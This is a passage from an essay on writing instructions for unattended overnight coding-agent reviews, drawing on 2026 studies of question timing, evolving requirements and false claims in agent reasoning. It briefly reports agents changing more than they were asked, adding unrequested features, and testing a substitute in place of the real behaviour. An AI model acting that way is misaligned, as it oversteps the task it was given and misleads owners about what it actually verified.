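In a long run, it also matters when an answer arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a fact from the agent and supplied it at a set point or not at all. When the fact concerned the goal, the average chance of at least one success in three attempts was 78% if it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% if it arrived three tenths of the way through, and 40% if it never arrived. Facts about inputs, such as which data source to use, stayed useful until about halfway. The tasks were few and took only 6 to 20 actions each, so the exact percentages may not apply to an overnight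 run.

Left to themselves, the agents asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with the first coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better, but the owner of an overnight run can avoid the problem by having the agent ask about the goals before the owner leaves.

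*LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks of asking questions: the interruption, the delay while work is blocked, and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. The drawbacks are greater at night, when a question asked at 2 a.m. could block work for six hours. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. An agent with other work to do can continue while its question waits, so having more independent work can be a reason to ask sooner. A review agent could do the same by writing down its question about the old bank files, leaving them where they are and going on to the next item.

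### Requirements nobody has thought of yet

Sometimes the owner doesn't know the answer either. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built 61 tasks in which a user's wishes develop over several stages. In one, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw first wants a menu for creating connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. Feng and colleagues gave twelve models the same final requirements in three ways:

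| How the requirements arrived | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with up to two rounds of failure reports per stage | 64.1% |

The agents did worst when they knew all the requirements from the start. In the staged versions, they had a separate turn for each new requirement, which gave them more chances to get it right. The result therefore doesn't show that knowing the requirements early hurt them. Failure reports raised token use by 47.2%.

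The later requirements themselves are more relevant to a reviewer who wants to prepare code for the future. Feng and colleagues sorted them into 147 groups. In 85 groups, the requirement depended on new information from the user or on something discovered later. Another 42 continued in a direction that earlier requests had supported, but an agent could have worked out the exact behaviour and built it early at little risk in only 16 of those. The benchmark's designers chose how each task would develop, so real projects may be more or less predictable. Still, these numbers are a reason to be sceptical when an agent adds flexibility for features nobody has requested.

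### Bug reports, logs and measurements

A program in use produces evidence about what it needs. At OpenAI, Codex can read the product's logs and performance data, so people can give it tasks like keeping startup under 800 milliseconds, or keeping every step of four important user journeys under two seconds. The measurements show whether the product meets those limits and often where it is slow, but people still have to choose the limits and the journeys.

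Logs miss problems that the program isn't written to detect. The import script's double payments cause no error, for example, so someone on the finance team has to notice and report them. Usage data also can't reveal an attack that hasn't happened yet, or a feature that people would use if they could find it.

A bug report is most useful as a target if the agent checks the same actions the user performed. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had skipped a relevant check of this kind or tested a substitute. For example, an agent might test an internal function for merging data while the live service still uses the old code. A test for the double payments should therefore run the whole script, not just the function that inserts a row.

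### What agents assume

Without a rule, an answer or a report, an agent has to rely on its own understanding, which is often wrong in places. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of four open-weight models over 400 runs on real software issues. The researchers found an average of 191 claims per run that they could check against the code, the task or a library's documentation, and estimated that at least 9.6% of these were false.

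The errors were concentrated in claims about code. Another model checked the claims and judged 13.5% of those about the existing code to be false, along with 14.7% of those about how a fix would work, but only 5.5% of those about the requirements. In one run, an agent added a function to reject invalid settings and assumed the program would call it automatically. The program called such functions only for top-level settings, so it still accepted the invalid ones.

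Most false claims did no harm, either because the agent corrected itself or because its patch didn't depend on them. But Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 failed patches to at least one false claim. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect 89.0% of the time. Correcting all of these claims led the agent to complete only 11.7% of the failed tasks, since many patches had other defects.

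The low error rate for requirements probably wouldn't carry over to an open-ended review. This benchmark's tasks describe the required behaviour in detail, so the agent can usually find what is needed in the task description, but the prompt "review quality and fix" doesn't specify any required behaviour.

People who watch their agents can catch some of these mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, and their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Nobody can step in during an unwatched overnight run, so the instruction has to prevent more of these mistakes.

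### A review request for the to-do app

Suppose 60 people at a small company now use the to-do app, and the owner wants to replace "review quality and fix". Before the run, the agent asks what will change soon, and the owner mentions time zones. The owner also collects recent complaints and looks at the server's logs. The new instruction contains three requests:

| Request | Where it came from | Finished when |
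|---|---|---|
| Use one function to decide whether a task is overdue | The owner's answer: each user will get a time zone next month | The task list and the reminder email both call it, no other code compares a due date with today's date, and all tests pass |
| Keep a task's notes when a user changes its due date | A bug report from someone who lost their notes | A browser test that changes the date fails on the old code and passes on the new code |
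| Open the task list in under one second for a user with 5,000 tasks | Logs showing that it takes four seconds, and a limit set by the owner | A timed test with 5,000 tasks stays under one second in ten runs out of ten |

The instruction should also let the agent leave code alone when a condition already holds, and ask it to put anything else it notices on a list for the owner. The agent then has no reason to add a guard against due dates in the year 9999. It might still replace the plain file with a database, but only if the file is making the list slow, and the timed test would show whether the change helped.

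These requests cover only what somebody has planned, reported or measured, so this review would miss a security hole that nobody has noticed. The owner could look for such problems in a separate run that, like Nakazawa's, requires a failing test before each fix.

### Whether better models will need to be told

One independent software engineer already relies heavily on Claude's judgement. The engineer stopped writing code in September 2025 and stopped reviewing it that November, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Before each merge, Claude reviews its new code for quality and clarity, and repeats this until it makes no more major changes. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also had a team of agents look for improvements across the whole codebase, and they found 35 issues, some of them serious.

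This is close to "review quality and fix", and the engineer is happy with the results. It supports the view that better models will work out most of the context for themselves. The failures Khatri describes also support it, since the agents lacked skill more often than they lacked facts about the project, and skill improves with each generation of models. Teams can also give agents more to read. If the bank's plan to replace its file format is in somebody's email, an agent with access to the email can find it.

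The engineer no longer reads the code but still supplies a lot of context, including what the code is for. The engineer discusses each feature with Claude, reads its plan, often corrects a misunderstood requirement or adds a missing piece, and then looks at the program's output. Claude also checks the production logs every day for problems.

The opposing view is that some of the context exists only in people's intentions. Ghimire and Damian cite computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that knowledge of a program's design is in its developers' heads. Böckeler argues in a note added later that a harness can make only part of developers' experience explicit, and should direct human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

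Both views can be right about different kinds of context. An agent with enough access can discover facts, such as whether the import script runs every night. But how long the to-do app's users should have to wait for their task list is the owner's decision, and an agent can't discover it until the owner has made it. A good model may learn to predict such decisions, as a longtime colleague can, and a prediction is often good enough for a change that is easy to undo. The finance team will probably still want an agent to ask before it deletes last year's bank files.
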